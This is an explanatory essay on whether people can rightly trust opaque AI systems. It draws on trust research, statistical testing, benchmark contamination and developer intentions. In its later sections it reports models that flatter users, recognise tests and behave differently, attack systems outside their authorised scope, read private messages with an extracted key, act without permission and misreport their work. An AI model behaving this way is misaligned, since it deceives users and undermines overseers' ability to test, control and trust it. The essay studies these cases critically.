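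Some of the reasoning rested on invented facts. Many people preferred a driverless overnight bus to a driverless lorry because they assumed the bus would have a driver. One respondent thought a system more likely to be accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but it did, and the pitch had called them "weighted networks". People also contradicted one another. A woman in Australia doubted that software could diagnose a skin condition from a photograph, while a woman in Japan thought photographs more reliable than recorded speech. One respondent thought language was easy for a machine because people agree on what words mean, and another thought it was hard because of accents.

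These respondents inferred a process from a product description, whereas Ben would infer one from 300 mornings of observation. An advantage of inferring from a record is that further observation can contradict the inference, though all three of Ben's candidate rules fit all 300 mornings. Vafa's participants may have had some idea of how a model works when they generalised from one answer to the next, but the experiment recorded only their expectations. These studies therefore do not establish what mechanism ordinary users attribute to a language model, or whether it changes what they trust the model to do.

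### Do category, reputation and manner weigh more?

Lee and See describe three ways people turn information into trust. In analytic processing, a person reasons from evidence about the machine, using a mental model of how it works. In analogical processing, the person judges the machine by its category, by rules, or by what others say about it. Affective processing is the feeling that follows when the machine meets or violates the person's expectations. Lee and See hold that affective processing influences analytic processing more than the reverse.

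When the process is hidden, analytic processing has less to work with, so trust should depend more on analogical and affective processing. It is hard to guess how much more, since Lee and See also believe that people seldom calculate carefully even when they could, and people who were not analyzing the process lose little when it is hidden.

Their review contains plenty of evidence that surface features affect trust. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one study a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were offset this effect. These findings don't show that such cues matter more when a machine is opaque. Testing that would require pairing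 the same photograph or rumour with two machines, only one of which people understood.

The survey shows how much a category can influence trust when people have little else to go on. Inie wrote four versions of each pitch, two in technical language and two in the style of enthusiastic news stories, and assigned them at random. For some respondents, the label "AI" was enough to rule a system out. One British man would not trust a budgeting tool at all because its name and description suggested AI, but said he would trust an email organiser with his data more than any AI. Both systems used the same kind of technology, but his version of the email pitch evidently did not use the word.

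Inie sorted the written reasons into four lines of argument, one of which she calls the black box rationale: "We should not trust what we can not question and explain." A few respondents with this view wanted to know about the process, or at least about the data. More characteristically, the view led people to trust systems whose users were qualified to judge the results. These people objected to opacity but would settle for someone who could check the output, which controls performance but leaves the process as obscure as before. Inie gives no counts because she wanted to map the range of reasons, so the survey can't show how common this rationale is.

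Language models are an obvious place to look for the effects of manner because they converse. Lee and See warned that a computer designed as a conversational partner might lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations. One of Inie's respondents similarly worried that a chatbot's paragraphs would all read well while their content was wrong, and that a learner would find it hard not to believe them. Again, these sources do not compare how much fluent prose sways people who know more and less about the model.

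### Faith before understanding

Zuboff's plant workers developed faith in the automation through understanding it. People may never understand an opaque system, so they would have to develop faith without understanding, as Muir and Moray's operators did at first, after reading what the machine was for. Lee and See give other examples of such faith, including viewers who expected better content from a television set that showed only news than from one that showed everything. They compare these cases to temporary work groups, whose members have to trust one another before they have any history together.

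Faith does not always come first, though. After ten minutes' practice with an adviser that had never been wrong, the students in Oduor's study gave it average ratings of about 3.4 for understandability, 3.3 for reliability and 2.8 for faith. Ratings on different questions are only roughly comparable, but these students don't seem to have started from faith. Lee and See's view that trust starts from whatever information people have fits these results better than a fixed order in either direction does.

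Frame and colleagues make a stronger claim, that relying on machine learning takes a leap of faith even for experts. They distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which a person gains by comparing a system's reasoning with her own understanding of the world, from *extrinsic* trust, which depends on outside assurance such as test results or an expert's word. Their example is a network that read mammograms 11.5% better than six radiologists, by a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, in a study of 27,367 British and American women. A radiologist who accepted only the answers she expected would reject those that corrected her mistakes, which are the reason to use the network. Frame and colleagues conclude that a system that outperforms people has found relationships people don't know about, that its reasoning can't match theirs, and that their trust in it can only be extrinsic.

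The point about answers is sound, but unexpected answers don't necessarily come from alien reasoning. A network might beat radiologists by applying familiar signs more consistently, because it doesn't get tired. Experts can also recognise good reasoning that they would never have thought of, as mathematicians do when they read a new proof. A radiologist can't do this with a network because she can't read its reasoning, and that would be just as true if the network performed worse than she did. The leap of faith is therefore a result of opacity, though superior performance makes it more tempting.

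Frame and colleagues propose to measure the leap by how far their learned model's recommendations differ from those of the expert-approved rules. Users can see from this how surprising the advice is, but not how risky it is.

### Objections to the framework

Frame and colleagues also object to treating trust as an attitude, because attitudes can't be measured reliably when people report only those they are aware of and willing to disclose. They would rather record whether people decide to act on a recommendation, whether they follow through, and whether the outcome shows that the trust was deserved. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance offers a reply, since operators may use automation mostly because they doubt their own skill. A record of actions also couldn't have distinguished Ana, who knew the old rule, from Ben until the sensor stuck.

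Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. The two can conflict, because reliable performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See allow that a simpler, less capable machine may then be the better choice, but they leave open when it is worth giving up capability to make the machine easier to understand. Doing so was presumably easier to consider for pump controllers than it is for language models, where no simple rule does anything like the same job.

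The most far-reaching challenge comes from Lee, one of the framework's two originators, and Erin Chiou in *Trusting Automation* (2021). They argue that research has concentrated too much on matching one person's trust to a machine's capabilities and has neglected how people and increasingly capable machines influence each other. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the people who work with it and helps resolve conflicts between their goals. Ana can't argue with a valve controller, but a user who knows nothing about the network can object to a language model's answer and see what happens. The user would still need some way to tell whether the model had changed its answer because the objection was right, since a model that changed its answer after every objection would seem just as responsive.

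## Can a good track record replace understanding?

A radiologist who can't follow how a neural network reaches its answers can still find out how often they are right. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a good track record can be enough for trust. They point out that people already trust many things that nobody fully understands, including medicines.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

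Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for at least half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Their confidence in both drugs came from what happened to the patients who took them.

Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

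A randomised trial can establish that a drug works without establishing how, because it compares patients who received the drug with similar patients who didn't. Where scientists know little about the causes of a disease, such trials are better evidence than theories about mechanisms. Defenders of opaque medical AI make the same argument for careful tests of a network. They add that doctors' judgment is also opaque. For example, a doctor who gives an elderly patient with diabetes a smaller dose than the trial participants received may be unable to say exactly how she weighed age against illness.

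Insisting on a system that people can understand may also lead to more deaths. Suppose a network misses 50 of every 1,000 tumours, and a simpler system that doctors can understand misses 100. A hospital that chooses the simpler system on principle misses 50 more of every 1,000 tumours.

This calculation leaves out the doctors, though. If they catch 60 of the readable system's 100 misses because its reasons look wrong, but only 5 of the network's 50, the readable system leaves 40 tumours undetected and the network leaves 45. Whether doctors would do this is an empirical question, and there is some evidence against it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites experiments in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see how the model worked.

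### Reliable methods and justified beliefs

Philosophers have a more general version of the argument from medicine. If Humphreys is right that nobody can know all the relevant steps in most scientific computations, it seems that nobody is justified in believing the results. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) try to avoid this conclusion for computer simulations.

Durán and Formanek start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. In Goldman's example, if a reliable machine makes a good cup of espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's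 results if the simulation is reliable.

Durán and Formanek describe several ways to tell whether a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can build different models of the same thing and see whether the models agree. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked before and consult experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself.

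Any of these checks might be unreliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated gives untrustworthy results if the program that generates its starting positions isn't really random. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to justify the process itself, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for relying on a check. They acknowledge that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

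Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and denies that a good track record is enough. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a track record is only evidence of reliability.

His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen criminal as more likely to be a criminal than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán describes this loosely as being right about 95% of the time. To rule out that the network had merely memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at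 random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still have no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, while the network measures facial features such as the distance between the eyes. He also doubts that the network would score as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

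The objection is convincing, but it is partly an objection to the process. Someone who decides that the curve of a mouth is the wrong kind of evidence for criminality is judging whether a method suits its task, which is the second half of Lee and See's process basis. To judge this, she needs to know what the inputs are, but not what the weights do with them. Durán's other signs of reliability also concern how people made the system, including whether the developers built in accepted scientific concepts and whether experts in the relevant fields took part. His version of reliabilism therefore doesn't require understanding the computation, but it does require much more than a track record, so Ben's 300 mornings would not be enough.

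Durán also thinks that looking inside Wu and Zhang's network would not have helped, because knowing which facial measurements produced the high score does nothing to justify the belief. But he allows that an explanation of the network could show that it used nothing scientifically relevant. This seems right, so looking inside can at least give people grounds to reject a system.

### Running a model instead of reading it

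Shen makes a bolder claim than Durán. He holds that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it, while the ability to interpret the model is neither.

He builds on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep a contract. A contract here is any behaviour the user counts on in a given context, such as accuracy, privacy or fairness. Like Frame and colleagues, Jacovi and Miller distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic trust, which correspond roughly to the process and performance bases.

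According to Jacovi and Miller, a person can trust a model to be correct without believing that it is usually correct. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a credit-scoring model is right about 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of applicants with short ones. If the two groups are the same size, the model is right half the time. But a loan officer who knows the pattern can rely on its scores for applicants with long histories and ignore the others. Jacovi and Miller imagine the user learning such a pattern from an explanation of the model. The loan officer could learn it equally well from a test that reported the results for each group separately, which supports Shen's case.

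Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model. A person may not know the model exists, may know about it but have limited opportunities to run it, may be able to run it at will, or may be able to both run it and see inside it. Suppose the contract is that a model will correctly label 95% of the skin photographs from a particular clinic. Anyone who can run the model on enough of the clinic's photographs can test whether it does, without seeing inside it.

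Shen argues that understanding is also not sufficient for trust, except with simple models and contracts. Programmers test complicated code even after reading it carefully, and scientists do not accept a new drug on theoretical arguments alone. Ana's 80-litre rule is simple enough for her to predict what the valve will do by reading it, but she would still be wise to watch the new tank fill once.

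Shen's argument that running the model is sufficient depends on very good access. The person needs plenty of cases from the situation in which she will use the model, a way to score the answers, and a model that doesn't change. Shen treats a model as a function that always returns the same output for the same input, and he counts the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input. He concedes that testing can take enormous effort in practice. He also says that someone who uses a closed research model through a website that limits the number of requests has only the second level of access, which by his account is not enough.

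### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. This upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

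Ben has seen the valve open correctly on 300 mornings. If the controller failed on 1% of mornings, he would have had slightly less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so he can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. Showing that the rate is much lower would take much longer, because the valve opens only once a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a day |
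|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so Ben would then need about 470 mornings to support the same 1% claim.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often people use the system and how bad a failure is. If the sensor sticks on one morning in 1,000, Ben has a 74% chance of going 300 mornings without a failure, but a 97% chance of at least one over the following ten years. A chatbot that fails on one request in 10,000 and receives a million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day.

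Software tests can run much faster than Ben's tank can fill, so 30,000 trials may be quite feasible for a language model. However, the trials have to be independent. If a tester asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, then 300 correct answers provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

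### When the cases in use differ from the cases in the test

The rule of three also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use. Suppose a system is right about 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If a test contains 90% common cases and 10% rare ones, the system scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

A user whose own cases are half common and half rare will find it right only

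0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

of the time. The system hasn't changed, but her error rate is 22.5% instead of 8.5%.

This difference in the mix of cases can turn a helpful system into a harmful one. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a user gains 4 cents for accepting correct advice and loses 16 for accepting wrong advice. At those rates, a user who accepts everything earns an average of 2.3 cents per case with the test's mix but loses half a cent per case with her own. If she knew the two accuracy figures and could recognise the rare cases, she could decline the advice on those and earn an average of 1.5 cents per case.

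Reporting results by group therefore solves much of the problem, provided the testers know which groups matter, which they may not. If 10 cases in a test of 1,000 belong to some unusual type that the system always gets wrong, those errors lower the overall score by only one percentage point, and nobody could detect the pattern from that score alone.

Shen says that researchers working on early medical AI models often made the mistake of testing a model on patients from one hospital and concluding that it would work at another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. IBM promoted it as a success in the United States, though Durán notes that critics consider many of the claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. The mismatch doesn't prove that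 the system was wrong, but a Danish hospital could not assume that the American record applied to it.

The problem is even harder with language models, because their users decide what to ask. If people give more questions to a more impressive model, as Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest, a high test score could change the mix of questions the model gets.

### Updates, leaked questions and recognisable tests

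An aspirin tablet contains the same active ingredient as it did a century ago, but the supplier of a language model can replace the network behind a product, or edit its standing instructions, without changing the product's name or telling anyone. Users then have a long record of a model they no longer use. Shen's assumption that the same input always produces the same output fails, and so does the rule of three, because the old and new trials come from different systems. Users avoid this problem if they can keep using one fixed version, or if they rerun their own tests after every change, though to do that they have to know that a change has happened.

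Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, can overstate a model's ability if their questions and answers appear in its training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen because developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of some kind and has memorised the answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions. It will get those 30 right, along with about 42 of the other 70, and score about 72%. It will still solve only about 60% of new problems of the same kind. Testers can reduce contamination by keeping their questions private or writing new ones after the model's training data was collected.

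Private test questions don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test, and it doesn't require anything like human awareness. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but training might produce something similar in a language model without anyone intending it. Test questions often differ from ordinary requests, for example by involving invented companies or unusually tidy problems, and a model could learn to respond differently to such text.

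Adding more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of real requests, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers will observe a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests would only make them more confident in that figure.

A model like this can still be the fixed function that Shen describes, because test questions and real requests are different inputs. Running the model at will, as he puts it, is enough only if the tester can produce inputs that the model treats as real. For a chatbot, the tester could use past requests from actual users, with their permission. Testing an agent that sends payments or changes files is harder, because testers don't want to move real money, and a simulated bank may differ from a real one in ways that the model can detect.

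### Is the new case like the old ones?

Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar situation, all else being equal. Critics of relying on a track record can ask how anyone can know which situations are similar. In his undergraduate philosophy thesis, *Contextual Trust* (2022), Kearns describes lending his car to an English friend who had recently passed his driving test in an American suburb. Kearns had a good record to go on because the friend had driven well on the suburb's quiet streets, but in San Francisco the friend went the wrong way down a one-way street.

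Kearns can see the relevant difference afterwards because he knows how people learn to drive. With an opaque system, people often can't tell which differences matter. Ben's 300 mornings are consistent with several rules that would give different results in the 500-litre tank, so he would need to know the process to know how far his record applies.

Defenders of the track record reply that understanding a mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either. Ana knew the rule but would still misjudge the new tank if the sensor converted depth into litres. Surgeons mistakenly thought they understood how breast cancer spread. Any explanation simple enough for a person to follow leaves something out, and what it leaves out may matter in the new case. Scientists therefore test drugs on patients even when their theories predict success.

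Defenders also propose that regulators approve AI systems the way they approve drugs for particular conditions. A system would be approved only for the tasks and patients on which someone has tested it, and hospitals would have to keep checking its accuracy. This should work fairly well for a system that reads mammograms, but it is much less practical for a language model, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do.

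In a well-known medical case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But if a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because its predictions would still have been correct.

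Defenders of the track record can correctly say that the hospital would be using the network for an untested task, because predicting who will die under the usual treatment is different from predicting who would die without it. But someone has to notice the difference first. A doctor who sees that the model associates asthma with low risk will notice it immediately.

Shen accepts that looking inside a model can reveal problems like this with little or no data. His example is an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, because the training photographs of chocolate sauce often included one. Anyone who learns this can predict that the classifier will do badly on a jar of sauce without a spoon, and needs only a few photographs to confirm it. If the explanation had mentioned the colour and texture of the sauce instead, it would have been reassuring, but someone would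 still have to test the classifier on the kind of photographs its users take to find out how often it was right.

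## Can confidence in the developer's intentions replace understanding?

Someone who can't see inside a classifier and has no test results for photographs like her own may still know who made it and what they wanted it to do. Trust that rests on this knowledge is trust based on purpose, and people place it in many machines they have never examined. A passenger stepping into a lift, for example, assumes its makers wanted it to stop level with the floor.

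### How an intention reaches the machine

The engineer who built Ana's old controller wrote the 80-litre rule to keep the tank from overflowing. If Ana knows what he wanted and thinks he was competent, she can guess most of what the controller will do. She can also call him and ask what it would do if a sensor got stuck, and he can work out the answer from the rule. He might have typed 800 by mistake, but anyone who compared the rule with his intention could find the error.

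The supplier of the trained controller also wants to prevent overflow, but its engineers can't write that goal into the weights. Suppose training produced the pair of weights that ignores the water level, and the plant later installs a pump that delivers 16 litres a minute. The tank will be full after six and a quarter minutes, but the valve will stay shut for almost four minutes more. No one at the supplier could have warned Ana, because they don't know which rule the network learned.

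Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from its published account of how they should behave. Training can teach something nobody meant to teach, and it can't cover every situation users will create. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, as the valve network did, and then go wrong when conditions change.

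Frame and colleagues add that people don't directly control how a learned system reaches its conclusions. If nobody has told them what the system is for, this lack of control may make them more doubtful that its purpose fits their own goals. The researchers expect more doubt when several AI agents work together, because users will find it harder to tell how the system trades one goal against another.

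### A reward that taught flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed the chatbot praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI had not intended the model to be sycophantic, and its published guidelines already prohibited this.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update.

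Users who correctly trusted OpenAI's intentions would still have been wrong about the model. Flattery is also hard for users to detect, because a flattering model's responses keep reinforcing their confidence in their own judgment.

### What developers publish about intended behaviour

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the guidelines for how its models should behave, in 2024. The Model Spec centres on a chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the businesses that build products on its models, and theirs above the user's. Some rules are fixed, so a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. Others are defaults that a user can change. For example, a model should not be abusive by default, but it should generally agree if a user asks it to make fun of him.

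In another of the Spec's worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists that the user justify the business ethically. A reader can use this example to form expectations about many requests she has never tried. Understanding the process would give her the same kind of expectations, but those she draws from the Spec hold only if training has worked.

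OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a reader can't tell whether a given rule describes the chatbot she is using or a plan for the next one. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

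Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI writes mainly for human readers and Anthropic mainly for Claude. For a user trying to predict a model, rules are more precise in the cases they cover. A description of character covers more cases, but the user has to imagine what someone of that character would do, and two users may imagine different things.

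### Testing models against the document

By early 2025 OpenAI had begun to measure how well its models followed its Model Spec, using prompts written by AI systems and reviewed by experts. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that the first results showed improvement over OpenAI's May 2024 models, with room for more. In March 2026 the company released a larger set of tests, designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI believes the scores show real and broad improvement over time, though newer models have a small advantage because older models are tested against rules that OpenAI wrote later.

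Testing many rules with a few scenarios each leaves little evidence about any one of them. If a model passes ten independent scenarios for one rule, its failure rate on that rule could still be as high as about 26%, at the same 95% confidence level that gave Ben his 1% bound. These tests can show a developer where its training has plainly failed, but they can't show a user that a particular rule is safe to rely on.

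### Staying within the authorised target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attempting difficult hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that presented the same temptation. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text, and planted a second copy of the string in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. The planted copy took real effort to reach, but less than the authorised one.

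OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model released that September, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The longer safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), puts Sol's rate at 55.4% when the model reasoned at maximum length. At that setting, Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts, so in nearly all the others it failed without going beyond the target.

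OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar traps, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The zero is therefore some evidence that Astra learned the lesson OpenAI intended and applied it to an unfamiliar case. However, the test used only two planted systems, and OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

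Other tests support the warning. OpenAI also checked what the models did after an error message or a content policy blocked them, and how often they caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in simulated office software. The UK government's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, then counted how often the models attacked software projects outside the exercise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the institute's rates, and the other rates come from OpenAI.

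| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted system | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without the usual instructions on asking permission | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software | AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol on all of OpenAI's tests in the table and much worse on the institute's. The testers chose all these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a simulation of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read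 messages.

The institute's results also suggest that Astra had learned to respect explicit limits more reliably than unstated ones. In one version of the test, the instructions didn't mention the internet, and Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI intends its models to respect unstated limits too, but it attributes misbehaviour in coding work to models' tendency to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. A user who knows only OpenAI's intention would not expect the wording of her instructions to matter so much.

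Evaluation awareness complicates all of these results. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of runs at maximum length, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Astra may have left the planted system alone because it suspected a trap. It may also have attacked the institute's simulated projects because it correctly believed they were simulations. OpenAI's October guidelines, as thezvi notes, address the second possibility by telling models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI reported in December that models which reasoned more about being graded or monitored heeded warnings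 more often in real work than in similar tests.

### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did.

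The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two might conflict in training because a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI wanted a model that was both persistent and obedient, and its intentions did not have to change for the next version to be more persistent and less obedient.

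OpenAI noticed the gap before the public did, so people who trusted it to hold back a model that failed its tests were right this time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause and keep the same underlying model for later versions. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that this version behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

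### Do stated motives change people's trust?

Lee and See's example of the television set that showed only news suggests that a label describing a machine's purpose can raise people's expectations of it. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested something closer to motive. Before about 300 people talked to a mental health support chatbot, the researchers told some that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. People who believed after the conversation that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

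The researchers changed only the statement about motives between these groups, so people's trust in purpose can change while the system stays the same. But part of the result compares people by what they believed, and people who trust easily may also be more likely to believe that a chatbot cares. The experiment also provides little evidence about reputation. A test of that would show people the same answers under different company names and check whether a well-regarded name made them better at deciding which answers to accept. A name could raise trust in every answer equally without making users better at spotting the wrong ones.

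### Commercial motives, liability and public promises

People have reason to doubt a developer's stated purpose because the developer makes money when they use its product. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet decided whether he is right. But the GPT-4o update shows that commercial pressure can affect a model even without cynical executives. A company would naturally train on ratings from satisfied customers, and those ratings rewarded flattery. Customers presumably also prefer agents that finish the job, which would push developers towards the persistence that caused trouble in GPT-6.1 Astra.

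On the other side, lawsuits and bad publicity give a company reasons to find and fix failures even if it cares only about profit. OpenAI shelved a finished model, which is expensive, while regulators and the press were examining its earlier incidents. This is better evidence of its incentives than of its goodwill, but users can rely on incentives too. Incentives work best for harms that people notice and can trace to the company, such as a break-in at Hugging Face, and less well when a chatbot endorses thousands of people's slightly bad plans, because few of them will ever know.

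Published commitments help with some of this. OpenAI promises in the Spec to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does the user no good. Outsiders can hold the company to the text, and because old versions remain public, they can see when it changes. For example, thezvi noticed that the October version lets users override the rules on controlling side effects, which nobody outside OpenAI could do before. But the promise covers only what the company tries to do. OpenAI could keep it and still train on a signal that favours flattery, as it did unintentionally in 2025. Outside evaluators may be able to detect this, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that the company has invited to try.

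Better incentives would make Ana's supplier test its network more thoroughly and respond faster when she reports a flood, but its engineers would not know which pair of weights they had sold her. If none of them thinks of trying a faster pump, the tank will still overflow, even if the supplier is honest, well insured and afraid of lawsuits.

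## Do feature-importance explanations show how a model works?

The supplier's engineers don't know which pair of weights they sold Ana, but they could run a program that scores how much each reading contributed to the decision to open the valve. Researchers call this feature attribution. It can also score words in a text or patches of an image, and it works on models that nobody can read. If the scores describe the computation, they would give Ana back part of the process basis she lost. Whether they describe it depends on how the program calculates them.

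### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one output at a time. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message from an online discussion group as being about atheism. LIME then does the following:

1. It breaks the message into parts that a person can recognise, in this case its words.
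2. It makes several thousand copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original message.
5. It picks a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a formula that adds up one number for each of those words present in a copy. It chooses the numbers that make the weighted sum of squared differences between the formula and the classifier as small as possible.

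The numbers in the formula are the scores. With images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, at most ten for any text. LIME found more than 90% of those words. But they acknowledge that its explanations, which add up a separate weight for each word, may fit the classifier badly if it responds to combinations of words, and they suggest showing users how good the fit is.

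### Sharing out the credit

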